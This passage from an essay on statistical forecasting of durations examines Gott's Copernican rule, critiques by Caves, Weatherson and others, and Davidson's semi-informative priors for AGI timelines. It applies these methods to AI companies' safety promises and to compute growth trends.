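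Caves thinks the question seldom matters in practice, because people usually know something about the relevant time scales. *Nature* was 123 years old in 1993, and Gott's rule gave it an even chance of publishing for another 123 years. Caves suggests a human lifetime might be a relevant scale for an established journal. If the journal had a constant one-in-sixty chance of closing each year, its chance of lasting another 123 years would be 13%. If the yearly chance of closing fell as the journal aged but still depended on the sixty-year scale, its chance of lasting that long would be 31%. He offers these numbers only to show how much a plausible time scale can change the forecast.

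The economist John Quiggin makes a similar point about human spaceflight in *Towards a survival analysis for the Copernicans* (2007). NASA and its competitors had missions scheduled for years ahead, so a sudden end was much less likely than Gott's rule implied. He argues that with only one observation, even a little prior information changes the answer a lot.

### The bet on six old dogs

Caves wanted to test whether Gott believed his own probabilities. In late 1999 he asked the members of his physics department at the University of New Mexico about their dogs, and he filed a notarized list of 24 dogs and their dates of birth. Six of the dogs were over ten years old, and for each of them he offered to bet Gott $1,000, at odds of two to one in Gott's favor, that the dog wouldn't live to twice its current age.

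Gott's rule gave every dog a 50% chance of doing so. On those odds, Gott could expect to gain $500 a dog, or $3,000 in total, with only an 11% chance of losing money overall, but he declined the bet. Physics World's *Life, longevity, and a $6000 bet* (2000) quotes him as saying "I don't do bets" and reports his view that the formula works for a dog picked at random from the list. According to Glanz's *Point, Counterpoint and the Duration of Everything* (2000), he also told a *New York Times* writer that Caves had chosen the six dogs unfairly.

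Caves contacted the owners in May and June 2008 and found that all six dogs had died. None could have reached twice its age before December 2009, so he would have won every bet. If each dog had had an independent 50% chance of reaching twice its age, Caves would have had a 1 in 64 chance of winning all six bets.

Gott later explained that the oldest and youngest dogs in a group are special by definition. He expected his 95% range to be right for at least 22 of the 24 dogs on the full list. Caves did not dispute the rule for a sample chosen without regard to age. He objected that Gott made forecasts for individual things whose ages he knew, but would bet only on the whole sample.

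Gott's explanation can conflict with his advice, in the same article, that the formula should work for "your dog" because your dog isn't likely to be special. The owner of a twelve-year-old dog can't follow both, because her dog is one of the oldest. She knows that twelve is old only because she knows roughly how long dogs live, whereas Gott had no such knowledge about walls in 1969.

This also limits what the bet can prove. Gott had written in 1997 that his formula was most useful where no records of lifetimes exist, and there are plenty for dogs. The six deaths are good evidence against applying the rule to everything whose age is known, but they provide little evidence about a condition with no known comparable cases. There, the forecast depends on the forecaster's ignorance of typical lifetimes as well as on the random moment.

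### A partial defense

In *How to Predict Future Duration from Present Age* (2006), the philosophers Bradley Monton and Brian Kierland think Gott was right about the main point, even if some of his numbers are wrong. They imagine a visitor to a park who knows nothing about geysers. Signs show that one geyser has been erupting for ten minutes and another for ten years. She would make the same forecast for both without the signs, but after she reads them, it seems reasonable to expect the second to go on longer.

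They call a change of this kind a Gott-like shift, and they argue that it often makes sense where Gott's exact formula doesn't. The formula gives a couple who have been married for one minute an even chance of separating within the next minute, which is far too high. But a couple who have been married for many years will probably stay together longer than one married for a few weeks. For adult human lifespans, the shift goes the other way, because older people have less time left. The direction and size of the shift depend on the prior.

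Monton and Kierland offer three replies to Caves:

- Gott's 1/L prior can describe the conditions that exist now, rather than all that ever exist. The factor of L is then already in the prior, and multiplying by it again would count it twice.
- The factor of L assumes that conditions start at random times. If every geyser in the park were known to exist now, long-lived geysers wouldn't be over-represented, and the factor would disappear.
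- The visitor may be more likely to come across a geyser at some stages of its eruption than at others. The 1/L in the last step would then be wrong, and the two factors would no longer cancel.

The last two replies show that Caves's cancellation depends on how conditions start and how people find them, but they restore Gott's formula only in special cases. The first reply does restore it, and Caves (2008) agrees that Gott's rule follows if the prior density for conditions in progress is 1/L. The remaining disagreement is whether anyone has good reason to hold that prior.

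Monton and Kierland borrow their argument from the physicist E. T. Jaynes. A visitor who knows nothing about geysers should make the same forecast whatever day she arrives. Her forecast for a geyser that has been active for ten years should also match her forecast for one that has been active for ten minutes, with years in place of minutes. Jaynes showed that these two requirements lead to a prior over lifetimes L proportional to 1/L. But Monton and Kierland concede that the argument is "not typically applicable in practice", because people usually know enough to rule out some lifetimes. For instance, the life of the Sun arguably limits how long anything on Earth can last.

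Olum also objects that hardly anyone believes the 1/L prior. It spreads probability evenly over all orders of magnitude, so any ordinary range gets almost none. Even with the upper limit of 10^5,000,000 years that Gott suggested, someone who held this prior in 1961 would have given the newly built Berlin Wall only about a one in a million chance of lasting between one year and 100,000 years.

The philosopher Elliott Sober thinks someone without data should get some, and make no forecast in the meantime. Monton and Kierland find this hard to maintain in practice. They say anyone would be amazed to arrive just as a geyser stopped after millions of years, and much less surprised if one stopped after a few seconds. This is a fair appeal to intuition, and it supports expecting things that have lasted longer to continue for longer, but it doesn't support any particular exponent.

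### Balanced but inaccurate

Gott's rule can also look better than it is. Suppose someone who will die at 80 estimates every year that she will live as long again as she already has. Her estimates are too low before she turns 40 and too high afterwards. Every lifetime divides at its midpoint in this way, and Ord uses this to show that in any population, if each member makes the estimate throughout its life, half of the estimates are too low and half too high. This holds even for humans, whose risk of death rises with age.

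The estimates can still be very far off. The woman who dies at 80 is wrong by 40 years on average, and in general the average error is half the lifetime. For the 1,600 invented promises, "as long again" is off by five years on average, while a forecaster who knew that promises last either four or twelve years would be off by two. The median remaining duration at each age gives the smallest average error, and "as long again" matches it when k = 1.

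The same is true of the 95% range. Gott calculated that it would be right for 96% of the people alive in May 1993, but acknowledged that it works better for the middle-aged than for the very young or very old. It gave Gott himself, at 46, a remaining life of between 1.2 and 1,806 years, which is nearly certain to be right but too wide to help him plan for retirement. Caves points out that the rule implies a 2.5% chance that a one-month-old baby will die within a day. The overall success rate looks fine because the errors at different ages offset each other.

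If plays open at a steady pace, about 95% of those running on a particular day should end within Gott's range, whatever their typical lifetime. Gott's successful tests on Broadway plays and world leaders used samples of mixed ages, so they don't establish that the rule is right for a play or a leader of a given age.

### Two plays and five companies

In *Against the Copernicans*, a 2007 post on the blog Crooked Timber, the philosopher Brian Weatherson found a different problem, which can be shown without data on lifetimes. Suppose play A has been running for 30 weeks and play B for 10. Gott's rule gives A a 75% chance of still running ten weeks from now and B a 50% chance. The condition "both plays are running" began when B opened, so it is 10 weeks old, and the rule gives it a 50% chance too.

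These three numbers can't all be reasonable. If B has a 50% chance of still running, and A and B have a 50% chance of both still running, the rule implies that A is certain to be running if B is. The same is true for any two ages. If A is x weeks old and B is y weeks old, with x larger, the rule gives B a y/(y + z) chance of lasting z more weeks and gives the pair the same chance, so A is always certain to last that long if B does.

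Several readers replied that the rule applies to each play but not to the pair, because the pair depends on the plays. Weatherson answered that the combination of any two conditions depends on them in the same way. He argued that if knowing about this dependence disqualifies the rule, the rule can never be used, and that otherwise the rule leads to absurd results.

If two plays of the same age close independently, and each has a chance of T/(T + t) of lasting t longer, the chance that both do is (T/(T + t))². The conflict arises because the pair follows the general formula with k = 2, while each play follows it with k = 1. A forecaster can avoid the contradiction by choosing a prior for the separate plays and calculating the pair's chances from it. But she then has to decide which conditions get k = 1, and she can't do that from their ages.

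The problem matters in practice to a regulator who wants to know whether all the companies will keep a safety promise. Suppose five companies made the same promise two years ago and all have kept it. The table gives the chance that each of three two-year-old conditions will last two more years. The first column of figures applies the basic rule to each condition directly. The second applies it to each company and assumes that the companies decide independently. The third assumes that all five share an unknown hazard rate, with a flat prior, and that their decisions are otherwise independent.

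| Condition | Rule applied directly | Independent companies | Shared unknown hazard rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| One particular company keeps the promise | 50% | 50% | 83% |
| All five keep it | 50% | 3% | 50% |
| At least one keeps it | 50% | 97% | 99.6% |

The first set of figures makes sense only if the five companies are certain to keep or drop the promise together. The other two are consistent, but they give very different answers for the whole group. With a shared hazard rate, the rule still gives 50% for all five, but each company's chance rises to 83% because the forecast now uses the companies' combined record of ten company-years without a broken promise. To choose between these forecasts, the regulator needs to know how much the companies' decisions have in common.

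Applying the rule directly also makes the forecast depend on when the last company joined. If a sixth company made the promise a month ago, "all six keep it" is one month old, so the forecast chance that the whole group will keep the promise for two more years drops from 50% to 4%.

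## Choosing the prior and the reference class

The forecast for the six companies fell so far because age-only rules do worst with young conditions. T/(T + t) is zero when T is zero, so a forecaster who applied the basic rule on the day a condition began would be certain that it was about to end. *Semi-informative priors over AI timelines* (Davidson, 2021) gives the example of a building that has stood for a month. The rule gives it a 1 in 121 chance of standing for another ten years, because it doesn't account for the fact that most buildings last far longer than a month.

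Laplace's rule also makes it too likely that a condition will end soon after it begins. Davidson writes about artificial general intelligence (AGI), which he defines as computer programs that can do virtually any cognitive task as well as any human, for no more than the human would cost. Historians usually date the field of AI from a 1956 workshop at Dartmouth College. Someone applying Laplace's rule year by year from then would have estimated a 50% chance of AGI in the first year and 91% in the first ten. Davidson points out that this early optimism still raises later estimates. After 64 years without AGI, the rule gave it a 20% chance of arriving by the end of 2036.

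### The first-trial probability and the pseudo-age

Davidson's repair is to let the forecaster choose the chance of an ending on the first trial, which he calls the first-trial probability. Write it as 1/N. The forecaster also chooses a number of virtual successes, which does the same job as the exponent k. After n trials with no ending, the chance of an ending on the next trial is

1/(N + n/k)

With N = 2 and k = 1, this is Laplace's 1/(n + 2). A larger N makes the forecast less sensitive to the record. Davidson imagines a traveler who has had ten dry days in an unfamiliar country. If she first estimated the daily chance of rain at 1 in 2, her estimate drops to 1 in 12 after the dry spell, but if she started at 1 in 50, it falls only to 1 in 60.

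The continuous version takes three steps.

1. Multiply the top and bottom of the fraction by k, which gives k/(kN + n).
2. Let each trial be a year, and write τ for kN years. The hazard rate at age T is then k/(τ + T), where the version without τ had k/T. Switching to months doesn't change τ, provided the forecaster also cuts the first-trial probability to about a twelfth.
3. Add up the hazard over the next t years, which gives k × ln((τ + T + t)/(τ + T)). The chance of surviving is e raised to minus that sum:

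((τ + T)/(τ + T + t))^k

The gamma prior gives the same result if the forecaster keeps the pseudo-age τ instead of setting it to zero. When k = 1, a new condition has a τ/(2τ) = 1/2 chance of lasting τ years, so τ is the prior median lifetime. The forecaster can therefore set τ to the median lifetime she would have expected before she knew anything about the condition's record.

With whole-year trials and k = 1, the exact pseudo-age is N − 1 years, which differs noticeably from N only when N is small. Laplace's rule has N = 2, so its pseudo-age is one trial. The seismologist Ada in effect assumed a pseudo-age of ten years, and Byron assumed one year.

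The table gives the chance that a promise lasts two more years, with k = 1 and three invented pseudo-ages.

| Age of the promise | No pseudo-age | τ = 3 years | τ = 10 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 month | 4% | 61% | 83% |
| 2 years | 50% | 71% | 86% |
| 20 years | 91% | 92% | 94% |

The pseudo-age determines almost the whole forecast for the month-old promise but hardly matters for the twenty-year-old one. Davidson accepts the basic rule as roughly right for a condition that has lasted much longer than anyone expected.

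To choose k, Davidson asks how far a run of failures should change a forecaster's mind. Suppose she starts with a 1 in 100 chance per year and then sees a century with no ending. Her estimate falls to 1 in 110 if k is 10, to 1 in 200 if k is 1, and to 1 in 1,100 if k is 0.1. Davidson thinks the fall to 1 in 110 is too small, because a century without an ending had only about a 37% chance of happening if her first estimate was right. He thinks the fall to 1 in 1,100 is too large and prefers values of k between 0.5 and 1. Records of past cases can also help. If their hazard rates were all similar, the forecaster has good reason to trust her first estimate and should use a high k. She should use a low k if the rates varied widely.

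### Davidson's forecast for AGI

Davidson worked for Open Philanthropy, a grant-making foundation that wanted to know when advanced AI might arrive. He imagined someone isolated from 1956 and given only yearly reports on the resources going into AI research and on whether anyone had built AGI. The condition was "no AGI yet", and he used four reference classes to look for the first-trial probability. The last column of the table shows the formula's result as of the end of 2020, with k = 1 and a start in 1956.

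| Reference class | Evidence | First-trial probability, per year | Chance of AGI by 2036 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ambitious technologies that a scientific field set out to build | 11 successes, with a median of 75 years | 1/3,000 to 1/50, with a cautious estimate of 1/300 | 0.5% to 12%, cautious estimate 4.2% |
| High-impact technologies that fields were trying to build in 2020 | About ten in progress, and fewer than half of one expected within a decade | Below 1/100 | Below 8.9% |
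| Inventions that transformed work and society | Two past cases | Below 1/130 | Below 7.6% |
| Notable mathematical conjectures | About 1 in 170 open conjectures solved each year | 1/170 | 6.4% |

Davidson had the best data on conjectures, but he considered that class the least relevant because proving a conjecture isn't much like building AGI. He gave the most weight to the ambitious technologies, for which he had only a list of successes. That list leaves out the fields that failed, and he tried to allow for them by using 1/300, which became his central value. His preferred range was 1/1,000 to 1/100, which put the chance of AGI by 2036 between 1.5% and 8.9%. He thought someone could reasonably differ from his numbers by a factor of three or more.

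His headline figure was higher, at about 8%. To get it, he combined the calendar-year forecast with forecasts that counted in researcher-years and in computation, both of which were growing fast, and gave a 10% initial weight to AGI being impossible. Other inputs he found plausible gave figures from 1% to 18%. For 2100, his central estimate was 20%, with a range of 5% to 35%.

If the prior allows for AGI being impossible, raising the first-trial probability can lower the forecast. With calendar-year trials and a 20% initial weight on impossibility, a first-trial probability of 1/100 gives a 6.3% chance of AGI by 2036, while 1/10 gives 5.9%. Someone who starts at 1/10 expects AGI to be easy, so 64 years of failure should greatly surprise them and raise their weight on impossibility from 20% to 67%. Davidson took this as a reason to avoid high first-trial probabilities.

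Most of the later discussion concerns the inputs and the assumption of repeated trials. *Grokking "Semi-informative priors over AI timelines"* (2022), a guide to Davidson's report from Epoch AI, a research group that studies trends in AI, calls the choice of reference classes and the upward adjustments for researchers and computation the two most important parts of the method. It also mistakenly gives Davidson's best guess for the first-trial probability as 4%, which is roughly his estimate of the chance of AGI by 2036 when each trial is a calendar year. The mistake shows how much the first-trial probability matters, because a value of 4% a year would have raised that chance to 15%.

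A LessWrong commenter on *Grokking “Semi-informative priors over AI timelines”* called the model "useless", arguing that the earliest attempts at any invention have essentially no chance of success, and that success becomes nearly inevitable once the necessary knowledge and materials exist. Thousands of ancient Greek inventors working for centuries, the commenter argued, would not have produced an electric light bulb. Another commenter replied that Edison found a working filament by testing thousands of materials, each with about the same chance of success. The first commenter answered that Edison's tests covered only the last stretch of a search that had gone on for most of a century.

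The critic is right about the early years, and Davidson said much the same in his report. He tried models in which AGI requires several separate achievements, so the chance of success starts near zero and then rises. When he held the chance of AGI within the first hundred years fixed, these models raised his calendar-year figure from 4.2% to between 5.4% and 6.9%. The objection is therefore stronger against forecasts for 1960 than against forecasts for 2036. But this result depends on not knowing how many achievements are still missing, and the method would be of little use to someone who knew that number.

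Davidson's 2021 report put the chance of AGI by 2050 at about 11%. By May 2023, he thought AI capable of taking control from humanity was "pretty likely" to arrive within 20 years, as he said in 80,000 Hours' podcast interview *How quickly AI could transform the world*. The difference between the two milestones explains little of this wide gap. He had deliberately left what AI systems could do out of the report, and described its result as a starting point to revise using such evidence. The passing of time without AGI would, by itself, have lowered his estimate. He calculated that if 2025 passed without AGI, the chance of its arriving by 2036 would drop from 8.0% to 4.6%.

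### One condition, many classes

Davidson's reviewers suggested other reference classes. One was ancient ambitions, such as immortality and turning lead into gold. Another was machines, timed from the first idea to a working version, as with the computer from Babbage to Turing. AGI belongs to all of these classes, but the classes have very different lifetimes.

Philosophers call this the reference-class problem. In *The Logic of Chance*, the Victorian logician John Venn supposed that nine in ten English people who go to live in Madeira are harmed by it, while nine in ten people with tuberculosis who go there benefit. He asked whether a doctor should send an Englishman with tuberculosis there. Both statistics could be accurate, yet they support opposite answers. Hans Reichenbach, a twentieth-century philosopher of probability, recommended using the narrowest class with reliable statistics,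 which here would be English people with tuberculosis. But each added detail leaves fewer cases, and a class defined as a safety promise by a particular company, about a particular test, under a particular chief executive, contains only one.

A forecaster who can't choose between reference classes can use several and give each a weight. For example, she might think a new safety promise is equally likely to behave like a marketing pledge or an industry safety code. She sets k = 1 for both, with a pseudo-age of one year for marketing pledges and ten years for safety codes (both figures are invented). On the day the promise is made, its chance of lasting two years is 1/3 if it behaves like a marketing pledge and 10/12 if it behaves like a safety code. With equal weights, the average is 58%.

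If the promise lasts two years, the weights should change. It had a 33% chance of lasting that long as a marketing pledge and an 83% chance as a safety code, so the odds are now five to two in favor of the safety code. The chance that it lasts another two years is 3/5 in the marketing class and 12/14 in the safety-code class. Weighting these by 2/7 and 5/7 gives 78%. The table continues the calculation.

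| Age of the promise | Weight on marketing pledges | Weight on safety codes | Chance of 2 more years: marketing pledges | Safety codes | Mixture |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| New | 50% | 50% | 33% | 83% | 58% |
| 2 years | 29% | 71% | 60% | 86% | 78% |
| 5 years | 20% | 80% | 75% | 88% | 86% |
| 10 years | 15% | 85% | 85% | 91% | 90% |

The forecast rises because each class implies a longer future for an older promise and because the weight shifts to the class with longer lifetimes. The shift slows, and the weight on marketing pledges never falls below 9%, because with k = 1 even that class includes some very long lifetimes. By the tenth year, the choice of class makes little difference to a two-year forecast.

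Weights on competing hypotheses need to be updated after failures, as an example from Davidson shows. Alex thinks there is a 50% chance that a button never makes a sound, and a 50% chance that each press has an even chance of making one. If he never changes those weights, he gives every press a 25% chance of making a sound, so he puts the chance of three silent presses at 42%. That contradicts his belief that there is a 50% chance the button never makes a sound, because three silent presses must be at least that likely. For AGI, Davidson spread his initial weight equally over first-trial probabilities of 1/10, 1/100 and 1/1,000. Updating the weights for the failures up to 2020 lowered the chance of AGI by 2036 substantially, from 9.5% to 5.4%.

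### The shape of the lifetimes

A forecaster can learn from a reference class how lifetimes are distributed as well as how long they typically are. The psychologists Thomas Griffiths and Joshua Tenenbaum (2006), in *Optimal Predictions in Everyday Cognition*, tested whether ordinary people take the distribution into account by asking undergraduates to predict the total length or size of something from how far it had got. One question asked how long a poem was, given the line number of a line quoted by a friend. Others asked how long a man of a given age would live, how much a film would earn in total, and how long a pharaoh who had already ruled for some years would reign.

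Griffiths and Tenenbaum compared the students' median guesses with the best predictions from real records. The best way to predict depends on the shape of the distribution:

- Film earnings and poem lengths roughly follow a power law, so the best guess multiplies the present figure by a constant. Gott's rule does the same, with a constant of two.
- Human lifespans cluster around an average. The best guess for a young man is close to that average whatever his exact age, and for an old man it is a little above his present age. Doubling would have an 18-year-old dead at 36.
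- Pharaohs' reigns followed a distribution for which the best guess adds a roughly constant number of years to the reign so far.

The students' guesses followed the appropriate pattern in each case. They overestimated the reigns, apparently because they assumed pharaohs typically ruled for longer than they did, but they still added years instead of multiplying. People who know something about a class evidently don't use the same rule for every class. The results are medians across many students, though, so they don't show that any individual knew the whole distribution well.

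The dispute between Gott and Caves also applies to the pharaohs' reigns. Griffiths and Tenenbaum multiplied the distribution from the records by 1/L, as Gott and Buch did, without the factor of L that Caves insists on. With that factor, the number of years to add to a reign's current length would shrink as the reign went on, eventually to about two fifths of its starting value. For power laws, the factor would change the multiplier, but the prediction would still be a multiple of the time elapsed.

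After picking a reference class, a forecaster should check how its hazard changes with age before using any version of the formula, because no choice of k and τ gives a rising hazard like the one for human lifespans. Davidson also points out that if she is confident a condition will end by some date, under his method she has to expect it to end very soon after it starts. He recommends a different distribution for such cases.

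### When a condition begins

A condition often has several possible start dates. For example, a company might have announced a safety promise two years ago but put it into effect only six months ago. The basic rule gives the promise a 67% chance of lasting another year if the forecaster counts from the announcement, and 33% if she counts from the day it took effect. Adding a pseudo-age of three years changes these chances to 83% and 78%.

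Davidson found the same pattern for AGI. With a first-trial probability of 1/100 a year, the chance of AGI by 2036 was 8.9% if he counted from 1956. It was 12% from 2000, when computing power comparable to the brain's first became affordable, and 3.3% from 1650, when philosophers began trying to represent rational thought in symbols. Starting in 5000 BC, on the grounds that people have always tried to automate their work, gave 0.2%. With a first-trial probability of 1/1,000, all the start dates from 1945 onwards gave 1.5%.

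The extreme figure for 5000 BC comes from counting a Bronze Age year as equal to a year of modern research. When Davidson weighted each year by its technological progress, everything before 1956 amounted to 139 modern years, and the forecast rose to 5.0%. The formula depends only on the sum τ + T, so starting in 1956 and adding 139 years to the pseudo-age would give the same result. Any earlier history that seems relevant can go into either number, but it should be counted only once. Durations in the reference class also need to be measured from the same starting point as the current age. If they run from the day each promise took effect, an age measured from the announcement is too high.

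### What counts as an ending

Suppose a company promises to test every model for dangerous abilities before release. After a year it renames the promise without changing its contents. After two years it narrows "every model" to models it considers a major advance. After three it replaces the promise with a longer policy that keeps most of the tests, and after five it formally withdraws the policy. The promise lasted one, two, three or five years, depending on which of these changes counts as its end.

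A change of name should rarely count, since nobody relying on the tests would notice. Whether the other three count depends on the purpose of the forecast. A regulator who needs every model tested lost what she needed after two years, while someone studying whether companies ever publicly abandon their policies would wait until the fifth year. The forecaster has to write down what counts as an ending before anyone looks at the outcome, or she will be tempted to pick the definition that makes her forecast right. She also has to apply the same definition to the past cases. For someone who cares about weakening, a database that records only formal withdrawals will make promises look more durable than they are.

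The difference can be large even when formal withdrawal is rare. Suppose, again with invented numbers and k = 1, that the pseudo-age is ten years for withdrawal and two years for weakening. A two-year-old promise that is still intact then has an 86% chance of not being withdrawn in the next two years and a 67% chance of not being weakened. If withdrawal and weakening are independent, it has a 57% chance of avoiding both.

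Replaced promises are the hardest to handle. Companies may well replace the promises they are finding hard to keep, so treating these as censored cases would make the class look too durable. It is safer to compare the old and new texts and check whether the duty in question survived.

The condition "no AGI yet" has the same problem. Davidson's definition requires AGI to cost no more than the humans it matches, and dropping that requirement would mean forecasting an earlier ending. Davidson admits that his method for choosing a first-trial probability is too coarse to reflect a small change in the definition.

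### When no class is credible

Some forecasters might prefer to leave out the pseudo-age because it depends on so many judgments. Davidson set his weights by intuition, and the inputs he found plausible gave answers that differed by a factor of 18. A critic could fairly say that the reference classes made a guess look like a measurement. The basic rule has no such inputs, and anyone can check the arithmetic.

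The best argument for a simple rule is that a forecaster can't avoid making some assumption. A legislator who waits two years to see whether companies keep a promise is relying on an estimate of how long it will last, even if she never writes it down. If no reference class is credible, an explicit default at least lets other people see the assumption and dispute it, and makes it harder for the forecaster to adjust the number towards the answer she wants. Even Caves accepts Gott's rule as a default of this kind.

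This is a good argument for stating a default, but a weaker one for setting the pseudo-age to zero. Zero is also an assumption, and an extreme one for a new condition, because it means expecting the condition to end immediately. A forecaster could just as openly write "k = 1, τ = 3 years, no good records" and let others change the numbers. Davidson published an interactive tool with his report so that readers could do this.

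Trying several values also shows whether the choice of class matters. As the pseudo-age went from zero to ten years, the forecasts for the twenty-year-old promise rose only from 91% to 94%, so someone who distrusted every reference class could use the basic rule without much risk. The forecasts for the month-old promise rose from 4% to 83%. Most voluntary promises by AI companies are only a few years old, and for these the forecaster has to look for comparable cases, even poor ones, or report the whole range.

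## Which clock to use, and chances of ending that change

So far every age has been in calendar years, but a forecaster can also measure a condition's age by the work people have put into ending it. Suppose no AI system can do a certain task, though researchers have spent ten years and 5,000 researcher-years trying to build one that can. Next year they plan to put in another 5,000 researcher-years and use three times as much computation as all earlier attempts combined. On a calendar clock, the basic rule gives a 10/11 chance, or 91%, that no system will be able to do the task a year from now. Counting in researcher-years gives 5,000/10,000, or 50%, and counting in computation gives 1/4, or 25%.

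The choice of clock should depend on what tends to end the condition. An open mathematical conjecture is settled when someone does enough of the right work, so the clock should count work rather than years. The amount of work done in a year can change quickly once AI systems start solving conjectures. According to Epoch AI's *Data Insights*, 25% of mathematics preprints acknowledged using AI in August 2026, up from 4% in April. Calendar time is better suited to a company's safety promise, because budgets, rivals and changes of management put pressure on it year by year. A forecaster could also count model releases, since each one gives the company a new occasion to skip the promised tests.

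### When effort grows exponentially

Let E be the total effort so far, and suppose it grows at a continuous rate g, so that t years from now it will be E × e^(gt). Using these totals in place of ages, the basic rule becomes

P(lasts t more) = E/(E × e^(gt)) = e^(−gt)

E cancels, so the condition's calendar age no longer matters. Its hazard rate is constant at g a year, and its median remaining duration is always ln 2/g years, the time it takes cumulative effort to double.

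If total effort grows fourfold each year, g is ln 4, or about 1.39, and the median remaining time is six months. The condition has a 25% chance of lasting one more year and a 6% chance of lasting two. A problem still unsolved after fifty years of work gets the same forecast as one unsolved after five, because in both cases half of all the effort so far came in the last six months.

This is exact only if effort was already growing at the same rate long before the condition began. If the work started with the condition, total effort starts from zero, and the chance that a condition of age T lasts t longer is (e^(gT) − 1)/(e^(g(T + t)) − 1). With fourfold annual growth, the median remaining time is 3.5 months for a condition six months old, 4.8 months at one year and 5.7 months at two. Age therefore matters for the first year or two, after which the six-month figure is close enough.

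### Which growth rate?

Published growth rates differ widely depending on what is measured. Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* (2026) estimates that the computation used to train frontier language models has grown fivefold a year since 2020. The computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter is growing only 2.5-fold a year. Epoch AI also estimates that Anthropic's spending on computation is growing fourfold a year and OpenAI's threefold.

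Growth in research effort is harder to measure. As a stand-in for the number of researchers, Davidson used the number of peer-reviewed AI papers, which had grown by 11.4% a year over two decades. *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026), which models agreements to restrain AI development, includes diminishing returns to computation. It assumes that computation quadruples every year but that quadrupling it only doubles the pace of research, so research capacity doubles each year.

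| What the clock counts | Growth per year | Median remaining duration | Chance of 1 more year | Chance of 2 more years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Computation in frontier training runs | 5× | 5.2 months | 20% | 4% |
| Anthropic's spending on computation | 4× | 6 months | 25% | 6% |
| OpenAI's spending on computation | 3× | 7.6 months | 33% | 11% |
| Computing power of new AI chips | 2.5× | 9.1 months | 40% | 16% |
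| Research capacity with diminishing returns | 2× | 12 months | 50% | 25% |
| AI papers, before 2020 | 1.11× | 6.4 years | 90% | 81% |

Most of these figures measure current activity, not a running total, but the two grow at the same rate once growth has continued long enough.

Raw computation leaves out improvements in how well researchers use it. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) notes that the computation needed to match GPT-2, a 2019 language model, fell by a factor of 700 between 2019 and 2026, or a factor of about 2.5 each year. Multiplying that by the fivefold annual growth in training computation shortens the median to a little over three months.

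Counting researchers has also become harder now that AI agents do some of the work. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports 3.1 agent-workdays for every human workday in the company's research organization by mid-August 2026, up from less than one before June. If both kinds of workday counted equally, effort per researcher would have more than doubled in under three months. But that overstates the agents' contribution, since more than half of the four-to-eight-hour tasks they completed successfully had needed at least one human intervention.

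Adding up workdays also assumes that quantity can replace quality. Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, points out that under this assumption, enough first-year computer-science students would do better AI research than Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's first GPT models. In a report described in Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026), the economist Philip Trammell argues that standard models leave out the difficulty of dividing research among many workers and combining the results. Both arguments favor a slower clock than one based on total workdays.

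### What a long record of failure should change

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) calculates that if the fivefold trend continued until 2030, developers could train the largest models with roughly 3,000 times more computation. On a clock that counts training computation, a limitation of today's models would have a 1 in 3,000 chance of lasting until 2030. That forecast is far too confident for someone who knows nothing else about the limitation.

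The chance is so low because the rule gives every doubling of effort an even chance of ending the condition, however many doublings have already passed without ending it. Training computation has grown about 10,000-fold since 2020, which is more than 13 doublings. If no model could do a task in 2020 and none can now, the rule gave the task about a 1 in 10,000 chance of remaining unsolved this long. A sensible forecaster would suspect that the chance per doubling is well below one half.

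Davidson avoids this problem by applying his updating formula to this clock too, counting each 1% increase in total researcher-years as a trial. If effort grows at a constant rate, every year contains the same number of trials, so the forecast is again (τ + T)/(τ + T + t), which does depend on calendar age. He justifies the 1% trials with a common economic model of research, in which each successive improvement of a given percentage in a technology takes more work than the last.

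In his version, fast growth acts through the pseudo-age. He expected a typical research field to grow by 4.3% a year and estimated that AI research was growing by 11%, so trials came about two and a half times as fast as he would otherwise have assumed. This shortens a pseudo-age of 300 years to about 120, so his central estimate for AGI by 2036 rose from 4% on the calendar clock to 8% on the researcher clock. It was 15% when he counted computation. Exponential growth in effort therefore makes age irrelevant only if the forecaster is sure of the chance of success per doubling.

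### A hazard that changes on a known date

Growth rates change too. Epoch AI found that the length of frontier training runs had been growing by about 1.4 times a year and would reach roughly nine months in about 2027. Runs longer than that stop making economic sense. It also expects the leading companies' computation to grow more slowly once they use a large share of the world's supply. If training computation grew fivefold for one more year and 2.5-fold in the next, the chance of a condition lasting both years would be 1/5 × 1/2.5, or 8%, compared with 4% if it grew fivefold in both.

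The same method works for any hazard that varies. The chance of surviving a period is e^(−accumulated hazard), as in the derivation of the pseudo-age formula.

Suppose a company's two-year-old safety promise has a hazard of 0.2 a year. In six months the company will sell shares to the public, and a forecaster expects pressure from investors to triple the hazard to 0.6. The accumulated hazard over the next two years is then 0.2 × 0.5 + 0.6 × 1.5 = 1.0, so the promise's chance of surviving is e^(−1), or 37%. Without the share sale, the accumulated hazard would be 0.4 and the chance 67%. The sale reduces the median remaining duration from three and a half years to a year and a half. The date of the sale also matters, since postponing it by a year would raise the two-year chance from 37% to 55%.

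In practice the forecaster won't know that the hazard is 0.2. With k = 1 and a pseudo-age of three years, her average estimate for a two-year-old promise is 1/(3 + 2), which is also 0.2, but the true hazard could be higher or lower. Tripling an unknown hazard has the same effect as making the clock run three times as fast. The 18 months after the sale count as 4.5 years, so the next two years count as five, and the chance of surviving them is 5/(5 + 5), or 50%. This is higher than the 37% for a known hazard of 0.2 because some promises have low hazards and survive even after the tripling.

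### Scheduled ends

Some conditions have an end date from the start. Suppose a company made its promise for three years, two of which have passed. The company has a 5% chance per year of breaking the promise while it is in force, and a 60% chance of renewing it when it expires. The promise has a 95% chance of lasting 11 more months but only a 57% chance of lasting 13. The basic rule gives 69% and 65%, which is too low before the expiry date and too high after it, and no choice of k or τ would produce the sudden drop.

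For shortages, the scheduled events are usually openings of new capacity. A gigawatt-scale data center takes about two years to build, according to Epoch AI, and chip factories also have long lead times. A forecaster can therefore often see new supply coming, but she still has to check which shortage it relieves. A new data center gives AI companies more computation to rent, but filling it with chips adds to the demand for chips. Opening dates also slip, so spreading the extra hazard over several months is safer than putting it all on the announced day.

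### Competing causes

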